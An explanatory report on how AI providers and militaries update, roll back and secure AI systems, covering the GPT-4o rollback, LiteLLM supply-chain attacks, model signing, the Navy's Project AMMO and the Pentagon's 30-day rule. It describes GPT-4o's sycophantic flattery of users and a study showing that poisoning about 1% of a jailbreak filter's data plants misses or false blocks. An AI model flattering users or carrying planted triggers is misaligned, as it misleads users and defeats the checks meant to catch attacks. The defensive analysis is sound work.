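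OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update because the users in the A/B test liked it.

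This A/B test resembled the first stage of a staged release, but a larger or longer test might not have helped. The test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so answers that pleased users by flattering them counted in the update's favour. OpenAI had also added such ratings to the model's training, where they helped to cause the fault, so the test was poorly suited to finding it.

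| Date | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | Released the update to users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored use and feedback, and recognised the problem by Sunday |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt as a stopgap |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Cisco can redirect requests to a filter that is already running, but a provider that has to move hundreds of millions of users to another model may need to treat the rollback as a new release. The provider should know how long a rollback takes before it needs one.

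OpenAI said afterwards that problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and deception could block a launch even if the ratings looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and announce small updates and their known limitations. Letting testers block a launch on a judgement they can't quantify makes sense for a general upgrade, where a week's delay does little harm. A vague doubt is a weaker reason to delay an urgent security fix, and the provider may do better to release the fix to a small group while testers investigate.

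### When the old version contains the hole

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the GPT-4o update closed a security hole, so restoring the old version was probably safe. Reversing a security fix makes the original attack possible again. *Known Issue Rollback* (Vernon, 2021) describes how Microsoft treats security fixes differently from other fixes in Windows. When developers fix an ordinary bug, they keep the old code beside the new code, and Microsoft can reverse that fix alone by changing a setting that determines which one runs. Microsoft used this method for about 80% of fixes in recent versions of Windows 10, but never for security fixes, because the old code is usually easier to exploit. Its documentation for administrators also excludes security fixes.

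An accidental rollback can go unnoticed. Bitdefender describes a 2024 case in which a Microsoft update fault removed earlier security fixes from some Windows 10 machines, leaving them at risk for months. Attackers were known to have used some of the reopened holes, though Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone outside the company knew about the rollback.

A provider may still have to reverse a security fix if its side effects are bad enough. Suppose the email assistant's new classifier stops every theft but blocks so much harmless mail that it costs users $8,000 an hour.

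| Choice | Thefts per hour | Cost to users per hour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the new classifier | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Restore the old classifier | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Restore the old classifier and close the exits | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Rolling back a security fix is the best choice if a stopgap is in place but the worst without one, because it reopens the vulnerability. The provider should therefore keep its stopgaps ready until it is confident in the fix, even after the release is complete. It should also release security fixes separately from unrelated improvements, so that it can reverse a bad improvement without reopening the vulnerability. If it restores an old model, it also has to restore the filter thresholds used with that model.

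Attackers may try to force a rollback. On Windows, someone with administrator rights can replace current files with older, vulnerable ones. A check of digital signatures alone would accept these because they are genuine Microsoft files. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) offers an optional lock against this, but warns that it also stops the owner from rolling back while Secure Boot, which checks software at startup, remains on. Uninstalling updates or reformatting the disk doesn't remove the lock. The lock makes sense for a well-tested security fix but is risky for an update that may still have serious faults.

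### How a fix reaches different users

A provider can finish a fix on its own servers long before everyone who uses the model has it.

| Where the system runs | Who has to act | Can the provider reverse a bad fix? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the provider's servers, always using the latest version | The provider | Yes, if it has kept the old version |
| On the provider's servers, with the customer pinned to one version | The customer, unless the provider ends support for that version | Yes, for customers who have moved |
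| On a customer's device | The provider sends the fix; the owner or an administrator may have to install it or restart | Only if the device can still start and receive updates |
| Anywhere, using downloaded open weights | Each person who has a copy | No |

Hosted systems are usually the quickest to repair, but a fix can take longer to roll out when a model runs on several clouds. In 2025, Anthropic's fix for a routing error took two weeks to reach every cloud that ran its models.

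Customers pin a version because they have tested their own product with it and don't want its behaviour to change. CISA advises software makers to let customers control when they update, but also warns that those who stay on older releases may lack critical security fixes. Suppose 90% of the email assistant's users get a fix after a day and 10% stay on the old version for 60 days. At the original rate of ten thefts an hour across all users, the first group suffers 216 thefts and the pinned group suffers 1,440. If attackers notice which users are still vulnerable, the pinned group will suffer more than 1,440.

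The provider of a hosted AI model can reduce this problem by updating the filters around the pinned version. The model's answers stay the same, although the filters may block some that used to get through. If fixing the weakness requires changing the weights, the provider has to break its promise of a stable version, set a deadline for customers to move to a new one, or leave them exposed.

Devices can receive a rollback quickly if they are online. In April 2020, a Windows update stopped some purchased games from running. Vernon reports that Microsoft's social media team noticed a pattern in about a dozen posts, when some 110,000 devices had the update. Two days later the company decided to reverse the fix, and within a day it had sent a setting that did so to 145 million devices. Most had not yet installed the faulty update, so their owners never saw the problem. But the setting took effect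 only after a restart, and administrators of company networks had to apply it themselves. For vehicles, legal approval may add further delay.

A developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back GPT-4o if it had published the model. A developer can release corrected weights but cannot make anyone use them. People who want the unsafe behaviour will keep the old copy, and honest users may never hear of the correction or may put off installing it because they would have to repeat their own fine-tuning and tests.

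The developer therefore has to complete any staged release before publishing the weights. It can first offer the model as a hosted service for several months, so that outsiders can attack it and the developer can repair the faults they find while rollback is still possible. This delays the benefits of an open model, but testing the weights privately for the same length of time would probably miss some of the faults that appear only in live use.

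## Protecting the update process from attack

If a provider can change every user's filters within hours, so can anyone who takes over its update process. That process is hard to close off because it depends on outsiders. A filter needs examples to learn to recognise a new jailbreak, and attackers write those examples. The software that trains, tests and releases the filter comes from many suppliers, and someone who breaks into any one of them may be able to reach the update process. CrowdStrike's outage showed that a bad update can spread widely in 78 minutes even when nobody intends harm.

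### Corrupted training examples

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting about 1% of a rapidly updated filter's training data could make it miss attacks or block harmless inputs of the attacker's choice. They worked with openly available classifiers, not any company's live filters, and before publishing they warned the developers they thought might be affected.

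Rapid response is especially exposed to poisoning because it generates many training examples from each observed attack, which multiplies the influence of whoever supplied that attack. Huang and colleagues conclude that such a system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulation all at once. That may be too strong, since one of the two defences they tested worked very well, though only against attacks that did not adapt to it.

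The first defence was a language model that screened incoming examples before the system used them. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean examples and missed 10.3% of corrupt ones on average, and 24.1% of the type hardest to detect. If 10 of 1,000 incoming examples were corrupt, the screen would catch about 9 and wrongly flag 38 clean ones at the average rates. One person could read all 47 in a morning. The share of corrupt examples would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Huang and colleagues measured only what the screen caught, so it is unclear how a filter trained on the examples that passed would behave. They also tried cleaning the flagged examples instead of discarding them, but this often deleted the whole text or left traces of the corruption.

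For the second defence, they generated the training examples with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. In a test on legal questions, the share of harmless questions that the poisoned filter blocked fell from 98% to zero. But they used fixed, handwritten attacks, and they note that other researchers have broken SecAlign with stronger ones. They also expect a specialised model to write less useful examples than a leading general one. This drawback may be acceptable, because Peng and colleagues found that the choice of generating model mattered much less than the number of examples.

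Huang and colleagues did not test the following measures, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning.

For each training example, engineers can record which account or researcher supplied the original, when it arrived, and which program rewrote it. If they later discover that an account was sending corrupt material, they can find everything derived from it. Without these records, they would have to discard all the examples from that period. The records need only an account number, not the user's name. Deleting old examples to protect privacy limits this kind of investigation, just as deleting traffic logs does.

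A provider can also cap any one source's influence. If an update uses 3,000 generated examples and no source may account for more than three, an attacker needs ten accounts instead of one to corrupt 1% of the examples. That is hardly an obstacle if accounts are free, so the cap should apply to something harder to multiply, such as paying customers or bounty hunters whose identity the provider has checked. A strict cap also conflicts with rapid response, which may have to learn from a single report of a new attack. One compromise is to let a source exceed the cap after a person has examined its report, with a text-matching rule providing some protection in the meantime.

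A trusted test set should contain only examples that outsiders could not have supplied or altered, and nobody should train on it. It also has to cover individual subjects, because averages can hide a targeted failure. If 0.2% of the email assistant's harmless mail mentions a particular bank, a filter that blocks all of it raises the overall false-positive rate by only 0.2 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 harmless emails would include about two that mention the bank. With 300 harmless emails on each of 50 subjects, engineers would have about a 95% chance of detecting a filter that blocks 1% of the emails on a given subject. That takes 15,000 emails, which software can check quickly. The test set is much less useful for finding hidden triggers that make the filter miss attacks, because engineers don't know which triggers to include.

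People can review unusual changes before a release. Cisco's staff already examine cases where an old classifier and its replacement disagree, though Cisco has published no figures on how well this detects poisoning. If nearly all the newly blocked emails mention the same bank, a reviewer should stop the release and find out why. Traffic from before the attack won't contain the attacker's trigger, so this review, like the test set, won't show how the new classifier responds to it.

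If poisoning gets through, more training may not remove it. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden triggers survived several rounds of retraining. Engineers would be safer returning to the last filter trained before the first suspect example arrived and retraining it on the later examples whose origin they trust. This could take an afternoon for a filter like Anthropic's, which took under an hour to train and up to two hours to evaluate, but rebuilding a large model could take weeks. Until the rebuilt filter is ready, the provider needs a stopgap against newer attacks.

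### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers who can replace the software around a filter don't need to corrupt its training data. They did this twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to model providers. Developers usually install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, which records about 15 to 20 million downloads of it a week.

In March, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys. This account combines LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

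| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March, 10:39 UTC | Attackers upload version 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8 |
| 1 hour 19 minutes after upload | PyPI receives the first report |
| 2 hours 32 minutes after upload | PyPI quarantines the packages |
| 24 March, by 16:00 UTC | PyPI and LiteLLM have deleted them |
| By 27 March | LiteLLM has replaced its credentials, paused releases and checked older versions against their source code |
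| 30 March | LiteLLM publishes a clean version, 1.83.0, through a rebuilt release system |

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer estimate is more plausible, because PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of those versions. That many downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's usual 1,700 or so.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that contributed to the compromise of LiteLLM. All steps of its build process shared one environment, the environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and the process always installed the newest version of Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. They believe the scanner stole the credentials while checking their code. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* questions part of this account,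 because the build logs its researchers sampled showed a clean version of Trivy.

People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its build instructions pinned each package to a specific version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned and fetched the latest version automatically. The damage lasted far longer than the compromised packages were available. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

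### How the repaired system failed

*Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) describes LiteLLM's new release system, which ran tests and security scans in isolated environments, kept release credentials in a separate repository, used short-lived credentials to publish on PyPI, and signed its container images. These changes addressed the March weaknesses well. But on 21 October, attackers got the new system to build, sign and publish a malicious version.

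The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) recounts LiteLLM's investigation. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key to an internal agent platform in a public repository. Staff soon noticed, removed the file from view, and noted that the key needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform, found a token with full control over LiteLLM's code repositories, and then stole tokens belonging to two engineers.

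Normally, a release also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to release bug fixes more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. With full control of the repositories, he might have found a way around the old rule too, but a device in an office is much harder to steal over the internet than a token. A company that wants faster releases should shorten its tests or add staff before it removes an approval that requires a physical device.

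A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the malicious version 27 minutes after it appeared on PyPI, which quarantined it 77 minutes later. The container images remained available for about two and a half hours. According to Help Net Security, about four and a half hours after stealing Amazon cloud credentials, the attacker was testing whether they gave access to AI models, so replacing them the next morning would have been too late to prevent this.

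### When to install an update

Operators who install every new version of their serving software immediately may install malware, but if they wait, attackers may exploit a flaw that the new version fixes.

PyPI recommends a cooldown, in which a developer's installer ignores packages published in the last few days (three in its example). Judging by recent malicious releases, even one day would help greatly.

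| Package | Malicious release in 2026 | Time until removal or detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM | 24 March | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, a telephone toolkit | 27 March | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Tensorlake, a toolkit for running AI agents | 8 October | Detected after about 11 minutes |
| LiteLLM | 21 October | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 17 November | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes for another version |

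The table includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Waiting a day before installing would have avoided all of them, but a three-day wait would have left operators exposed to the attacks on LMDeploy for at least 59 hours. PyPI therefore advises developers to let security updates bypass the cooldown, as two common update tools do by default. This exception gives attackers a reason to disguise malware as an urgent fix, so someone should read the published warning and compare the new code with the old before updating a gateway that holds a company's keys.

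Pinning a version carries the same risk as waiting. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had verified one. According to LiteLLM (2026), the SQL injection flaw that attackers exploited in April was present in every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Version 1.82.6 and the release of 30 March contained no malware, but both had that flaw. Operators who pinned either one and then stopped updating were exposed to the April attack.

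Pinning a package by version number alone may also be insufficient. Until July 2026, someone who stole a project's publishing credentials could add a new file to an old, trusted release on PyPI. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (post quoted in Willison, 2026). A lock file is safer because it stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each package. The installer rejects a file whose contents have changed, even if its name and version are the same.

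Makers of serving software can make patching safer by also fixing older versions, so that customers don't have to accept unrelated changes along with a security fix. LiteLLM did this in 2026 for a flaw that let outsiders bypass its login under certain conditions. Leaving a fix out of a release can cause outages even when no attacker is involved. In August, LiteLLM began hiding credentials in its records of failed requests, and the change made memory use grow with every retry. Its engineers merged a fix on 3 September, but LiteLLM (2026) admits that they left it out of the version they declared stable two days later. One customer's gateway then crashed repeatedly between 7 and 9 September. Operators therefore have good reason to test even security updates before installing them.

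LiteLLM also plans to share fixes for its most severe flaws privately with organisations before publishing them, because attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack from a public patch. This should help organisations that install the private fix promptly. Everyone else stays vulnerable for longer, and an attacker who obtains the private fix can study it while most users have no patch. The private period should therefore last days rather than weeks.

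### Cleaning up after an intrusion

Attackers can still use credentials stolen by a malicious package after the package is removed. Datadog Security Labs advised treating every machine that had installed the March versions of LiteLLM as if all its credentials had leaked. For an email assistant, those credentials could include the keys to its model provider, its database and its users' mailboxes.

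The attack on Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, shows why replacing stored credentials may not be enough. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that the attackers uploaded another malicious version two minutes after PyPI quarantined the first, so they still had permission to publish. The malware also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) quotes Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder as saying that a build machine able to request tokens is itself a credential. Tokens already issued by a cloud service may keep working after the owner changes the stored password.

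The order of the steps matters as well. The Tensorlake malware watched the tokens it had stolen and could, in some circumstances, erase the user's home directory if someone revoked one, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The malicious Agent Framework ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework. A sensible order is therefore:

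1. Disconnect the affected machines without starting Python or the package installer again, and keep a copy for investigators.
2. From a clean machine, revoke publishing rights, stored keys and active tokens.
3. Check that the old credentials no longer work. LiteLLM would have found its forgotten master key in May if someone had tried to log in with it.
4. Rebuild the machines from a clean base, with packages that match known hashes.
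5. Give the rebuilt machines new credentials, with narrower permissions and short lifetimes.
6. Search cloud and repository records for new accounts, changed permissions and unexplained releases.

An attacker can use a stolen key in the minutes it takes to disconnect a machine. If the provider can't isolate every machine quickly, it should revoke its most powerful keys anyway and accept that it may lose some files, which it can restore from backups. It should do this even before it knows how the attacker got in. In October, LiteLLM first suspected a recently patched flaw and only later traced the intrusion to the leaked key.

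Some precautions limit what a malicious package can do before anyone detects it. Paulsen recommends installing packages from an internal store of approved versions, deleting build environments after each job, and letting them connect only to approved addresses. Blocking the connection to an attacker's server prevents a package from sending stolen keys there, even if its malicious code is well hidden.

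### What a signed model proves

The email assistant's provider may also download model weights or a filter from another company. A digital signature lets it check who issued the files and whether anyone has altered them since. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

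1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads.
2. It lists these hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher should hold.
3. The user's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.
4. It then checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed a file or the manifest, the check fails.

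The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models. A single signature covers all the files, which prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with altered settings.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The program that checks the signatures comes from PyPI, so NVIDIA advises users to compare the program's hash with the expected one before trusting its results. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the same signing format.

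A valid signature does not show how a model behaves. If someone poisoned the training data to plant a hidden trigger before the publisher signed the weights, the signature check will succeed and the trigger will still work. The check will also succeed if an attacker controls the signing process, as in LiteLLM's October release. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later and has since moved to keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the release system instead of a stored key. This removes a key that attackers could steal, but an attacker who controls the release system can still sign with its identity.

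Records of how software was built can reveal problems that a signature check misses. The October container image had a valid signature, but its build records listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the recorded source with the expected one would have rejected the image because of the extra hyphen.

If an attacker replaces a model's weights with an older signed version, a signature check will accept them, as it does with old Windows files. The provider should therefore keep its own list of accepted versions and remove a version once it learns of a serious flaw in it.

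Checking old releases is harder for models than for ordinary software. After the March attack, LiteLLM could compare its earlier packages with readable source code. Nobody can read a model's weights the way they read code, and retraining the model seldom reproduces them exactly. A hash recorded before the intrusion can show that the weights haven't changed since, but engineers still have to test whether the model was safe to begin with. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let publishers include the sources of the training data in the signed record. That would help a provider find out which models used a dataset later found to be poisoned, if the publisher had listed its sources honestly and completely.

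## Updating and repairing AI systems in the field

The provider of a hosted assistant can monitor its traffic, retrain a filter and move users to the new version within days. A mine-hunting underwater drone has no connection that would allow this. Its operators may not learn of a failure until the drone surfaces, the recordings that would explain the failure are on board, and the company that trained the model may be on another continent. All four parts of the exposure window therefore take longer, unless the people and equipment needed to repair the system are nearby.

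### Why the work moves closer to the user

Forward support means placing data handling, retraining, testing and some of the engineers near where the AI system is used. Armies have long done this with vehicle mechanics. It makes sense for AI when links home are slow or jammed, when commanders forbid transmissions that would reveal a ship's position, or when conditions change faster than a distant supplier can react.

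Suppose a mine-hunting drone returns with a terabyte of sonar recordings and its ship has a satellite link of 10 megabits per second. Sending all the recordings home would take more than nine days, while a finished model of 100 megabytes could come back over the same link in 80 seconds. The crew could send only the 1% of the data around objects that the model flagged, which would take a little over two hours, but engineers would never see the mines it missed, so someone on site has to look through the rest.

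A crew's equipment limits the changes it can make to an AI system in the field. DSIAC's *Aligning the Navy's Fleet Experimentation With Capability Development* describes sailors at an exercise launching mine-hunting drones from a beach with very little support equipment, while a colleague programmed a mission on a rugged laptop. A team like that could probably change a detection threshold or switch to another stored model. Retraining usually requires a server with graphics chips, which a base or a large ship can house. Designing a new model still requires a laboratory at home.

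Forward support makes testing less independent. The people who test a repair are often the ones who need it the next day, and there may be nobody nearby to overrule them.

### How Project AMMO updates a mine-hunting drone

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is a well-documented attempt to shorten this kind of repair. It began in 2022, when the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, looked for a way to keep target-recognition models up to date. According to Verdict (2024), they were concerned that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or a changing environment. The models must distinguish explosives from harmless objects like fish traps, and the background matters a great deal. Alex Campbell of DIU told Bloomberg, in a 2024 article republished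 by gCaptain, that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii.

The Navy has not published a full procedure, but its accounts and those of its suppliers suggest a cycle like this:

1. The drone finishes its search and comes to the surface. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so the drone can't send much while submerged.
2. The crew unloads the sonar data and camera images, along with the model's judgements about them.
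3. Sailors or specialists label the objects as mines, fish traps, rocks and so on. Divers or a camera may have to settle doubtful cases.
4. Developers retrain the model on the new examples together with old ones. ExecutiveBiz names Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory among the developers.
5. Engineers shrink the model to fit the drone's small computer, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size.
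6. Someone approves the shrunken model after testing it on recordings that it was not trained on. They need to test this version because shrinking can change what a model detects. They should also include older types of mine, in case the new model has stopped recognising them.
7. The crew loads the model onto the drone. According to gCaptain, the Navy can now send it remotely when the drone surfaces, without taking the drone out of the water.

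Five companies supplied tools for Project AMMO. Domino Data Lab's software connects the other tools and gives developers a shared place to train models. The software runs in a restricted part of Amazon's cloud that the Pentagon has cleared for sensitive data, according to Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. The data still has to reach a cloud server before anyone can retrain there, so Project AMMO is only partly forward support. Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* describes software that fits models of different sizes to the drones. Fiddler AI is among the suppliers of tools for monitoring the models after deployment, which the Navy had found difficult, according to Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*.

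Separating software updates from hardware maintenance probably saved the most time. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains that new recognition software used to wait for a drone's next hardware maintenance. A model could be ready for months before any drone used it.

Even with monitoring, a missed mine raises no alarm, as with any detector. If the model dismisses 20,000 images on a mission, ten of which show mines, sailors who check a random 500 of the dismissed images have only a 22% chance of seeing even one of the ten. They can improve their chances by concentrating on images that were difficult for the model to classify, but these may not include a mine of an unfamiliar type.

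### How fast the updates are

The main evidence comes from an exercise in autumn 2023. Crews collected sensor data, developers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and the operators received the updated models. DIU reported that this process took 97% less time than before, and also described the change as a fall from six months to a few days. Other accounts, mostly from companies that sell the tools, give slightly different times.

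| Who gives the figure | Source type | Work covered | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIU, in Verdict | Official | Updating a model | Six months | A few days |
| DIU, in ExecutiveBiz | Official | Updating models on the drones | Not given | 97% less time |
| A DIU project leader, in gCaptain | Official | Deploying a model | Six months | Less than a week |
| Domino Data Lab | Vendor | Deploying a model | Six months | Six days |
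| Domino Data Lab | Vendor | Retraining a model | 12 months | Six days |
| Latent AI | Vendor | Updating a model | Six months | A few days |

Most of these figures are more consistent than they seem, since a 97% cut from six months leaves about five and a half days. But Domino's total is 12 days if retraining and deployment take six days each and happen one after the other. The agreement adds little confidence, because the companies worked on the same project and may be repeating its results. It is also unclear when the timing began. If it began once the crew had labelled data, the figures omit the time needed to notice that the old model was failing.

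None of them measures accuracy. A crew could load a new model every six days and find fewer mines with each one. Campbell said the technology had halved the time needed to search the ocean floor, and that missions were two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors. Those are real savings if the drones still find the mines, but he gave no detection rate. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force worked with the project, said his sailors had remained confident in the models' performance, but he gave no figures either. An outsider can tell that the Navy delivers models much faster, but can tell very little about whether the models have improved.

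A speed target could make this worse. According to Domino, the Navy's July 2026 data and AI strategy introduces a measure called Mean Time to Effect, the time from raw sensor data to an operational result. Units that must reduce this time will be tempted to shorten the approval step, unless the Navy also tracks the share of mines they miss.

The Navy has kept increasing its spending. DIU's contracts with the five companies had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. In April 2025 Domino's work received $16.5 million, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the project was expanding beyond mines. A year later Domino won a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), a Reuters report of 1 May, links the contract to the Strait of Hormuz, where President Trump had said that the Navy was clearing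 Iranian mines. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, gave the hypothetical example of drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic, which he said could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of the year it would once have taken. This was the seller's claim, and the Navy had no immediate comment. The contract is good evidence that the Navy wants faster updates, but it doesn't show that a retrained drone has found a mine in the strait.

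### Ukraine's shorter and looser cycle

Ukraine's drone crews face an opponent who reacts much faster. Russian forces jam the radio links pilots use to steer small attack drones and the satellite signals larger drones use to navigate. The repair may be a new frequency, another antenna or changed firmware in the radio or flight controller. It may also be image-recognition software that follows a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone over the last stretch after the link fails. Only the image-recognition software normally involves machine learning, so many of these repairs are easier to check than a retrained model.

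Technicians do much of the work in the units' own workshops, rewiring and reprogramming drones before handing them to crews. Small manufacturers stay in direct contact with the crews and build successful changes into later batches. By most accounts, a simple change of frequency takes hours or days and new guidance software takes weeks or longer. An improvement's advantage may last a few weeks or months before the other side copies or counters it. These figures are rough estimates by soldiers, manufacturers and visiting analysts, not results from a timed exercise like the Navy's, so the two countries' cycles can't be compared precisely.

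Fixes spread between units through personal contacts, private chat groups and manufacturers who send new firmware to several customers. Brave1, a government programme, helps fund developers and connects them with the armed forces. Good ideas can spread through these channels without waiting for a headquarters to approve them, but they spread unevenly. One brigade may have solved a problem that still makes its neighbour lose drones every day. Crews also have a reason to keep quiet, because a widely shared fix is more likely to reach the enemy.

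Ukraine can test less because a failed update to a small attack drone usually means losing one cheap aircraft and missing a target. The crew sees the failure within minutes and can change the software before the next flight. A mine-hunting model that fails may classify a mined shipping lane as safe, and the mistake could go unnoticed until a tanker hits a mine. The Navy would be wrong to test as little as Ukraine does, but it could learn from how closely Ukrainian engineers work with users.

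### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

The US defence department, now called the Department of War, wants to deploy new general-purpose commercial AI models quickly. In a memorandum issued on 9 January, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries from AI companies so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The ability to do this is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. The memorandum requires the department to be able to field a model within 30 days, not to field every model by then, but the difference may be small in practice because the office reports monthly on its speed.

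Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum also calls for removing "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. The wording leaves it unclear whether he wants to remove obstacles to testing or regards testing as an obstacle. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that isn't set by statute.

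There is a good case for the part of this policy that speeds up security authorisation. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an essay mostly critical of the policy, reports that a single security authorisation for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. A department that waited that long would be using models several generations old, with weaknesses that attackers had studied for a year or more. But this authorisation certifies that a system is secure enough for the network, so it can be shortened without also shortening the tests of how a model behaves in a military task.

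The department has updated a model from an existing supplier faster than it has added new suppliers. An unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, but did not say what tests the model had passed in that time. Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for its staff. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived only on 31 August, together with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

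Some of the testing measured user preference rather than reliability. In March, after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon began comparing replacements for Claude. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that the aim was to see which models 25 "power users" preferred. Experienced users can judge whether a model is convenient, but OpenAI's GPT-4o test had already shown that people may prefer a model with a serious fault.

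### What the testers object to

The Pentagon had reduced its independent testing before it set the 30-day target. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered staff cuts of more than half at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. He said in the order that the office did redundant work and slowed deployment. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials agreed that weapons might arrive sooner, but warned that the department could lose critical independent oversight. According to War on the Rocks, the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

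Other objections concern the pace itself. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, argues that independent assessment of suppliers' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She was commenting on the department's 2025 contracts with AI companies, before the 30-day rule existed. Her example of the danger is Grok, which praised Hitler in 2025 after an update to its system prompt. Testing a model only once, on arrival, would miss such a problem if the supplier changed the prompt the next day.

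Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the department's first AI chief, says the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updates (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) acknowledge that the Navy has updated combat software on ships already at sea, but ask how commanders will know what will work in battle. Schmidt used to direct the test office, so he has some attachment to it and knows first-hand what it could do.

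A War on the Rocks essay argues that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, its operators will learn to distrust it and work around it, so rushing the tests may slow adoption. The essay reports that in 2024 Maven, the military's targeting system, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old and cover only one system's object recognition, so they are weak evidence about commercial language models in 2026. The stronger point is that the department has no independent benchmarking of its own to show whether the gap has closed.

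The department has recognised some of this. In March 2026, two months after the 30-day target was announced, DIU began looking for a system that could test new models continuously as companies release them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, had already recommended that weapons testers in general help plan purchases and test repeatedly during development, partly on "digital twins", which are detailed simulations of a system. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

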